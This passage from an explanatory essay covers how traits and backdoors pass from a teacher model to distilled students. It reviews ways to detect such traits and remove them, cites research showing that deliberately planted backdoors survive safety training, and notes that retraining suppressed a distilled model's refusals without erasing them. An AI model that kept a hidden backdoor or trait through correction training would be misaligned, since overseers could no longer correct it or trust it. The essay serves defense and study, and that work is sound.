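Comparing several students of one teacher might solve part of the problem. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) uses one teacher to generate several datasets and fine-tunes the same base model on each, producing one weight update per dataset. By the shared-start argument, each update should contain some of the teacher's trait, so a tester can look for it without first listing candidate traits. This method would suit K2 Think's developers, who could generate new data from its open-weight teacher, but not a laboratory that distills Claude into its own model.

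It may also be possible to weaken a trait without identifying it. Blank and colleagues weakened a student's preference for an animal by undoing its shift along the student vector. They did not need to know which animal the student favored, because they computed the vector by comparing the student with its base model. However, their student had been trained only on numbers. In an ordinary distilled model, much of the average change from the base model would be improvements the developer wants to keep.

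### What later training removes

Most developers train the student further after distillation, using domestic texts, examples of approved behavior, or reinforcement learning. The main experiments on inherited preferences tested students right after distillation, so they don't measure how much of a preference survives further training. Javaheri and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to distilled students, but tested them only on mathematics.

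The best evidence on backdoors comes from models trained to have them directly. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found that these backdoors could survive supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial prompts, and that the largest models kept them most reliably. A backdoor that a student learned from a teacher is often weaker, so it might be easier to remove.

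Targeted training can work when the developer knows what to remove. Perplexity's retraining of R1's Llama student worked until compression brought some refusals back, which suggests that the training had suppressed them instead of erasing them. The unlearning experiments suggest that distilling the retrained model again, into a student with fresh weights, might help. Doing so made suppressed capabilities much harder to restore in those experiments, but it hasn't been tested on inherited political refusals.
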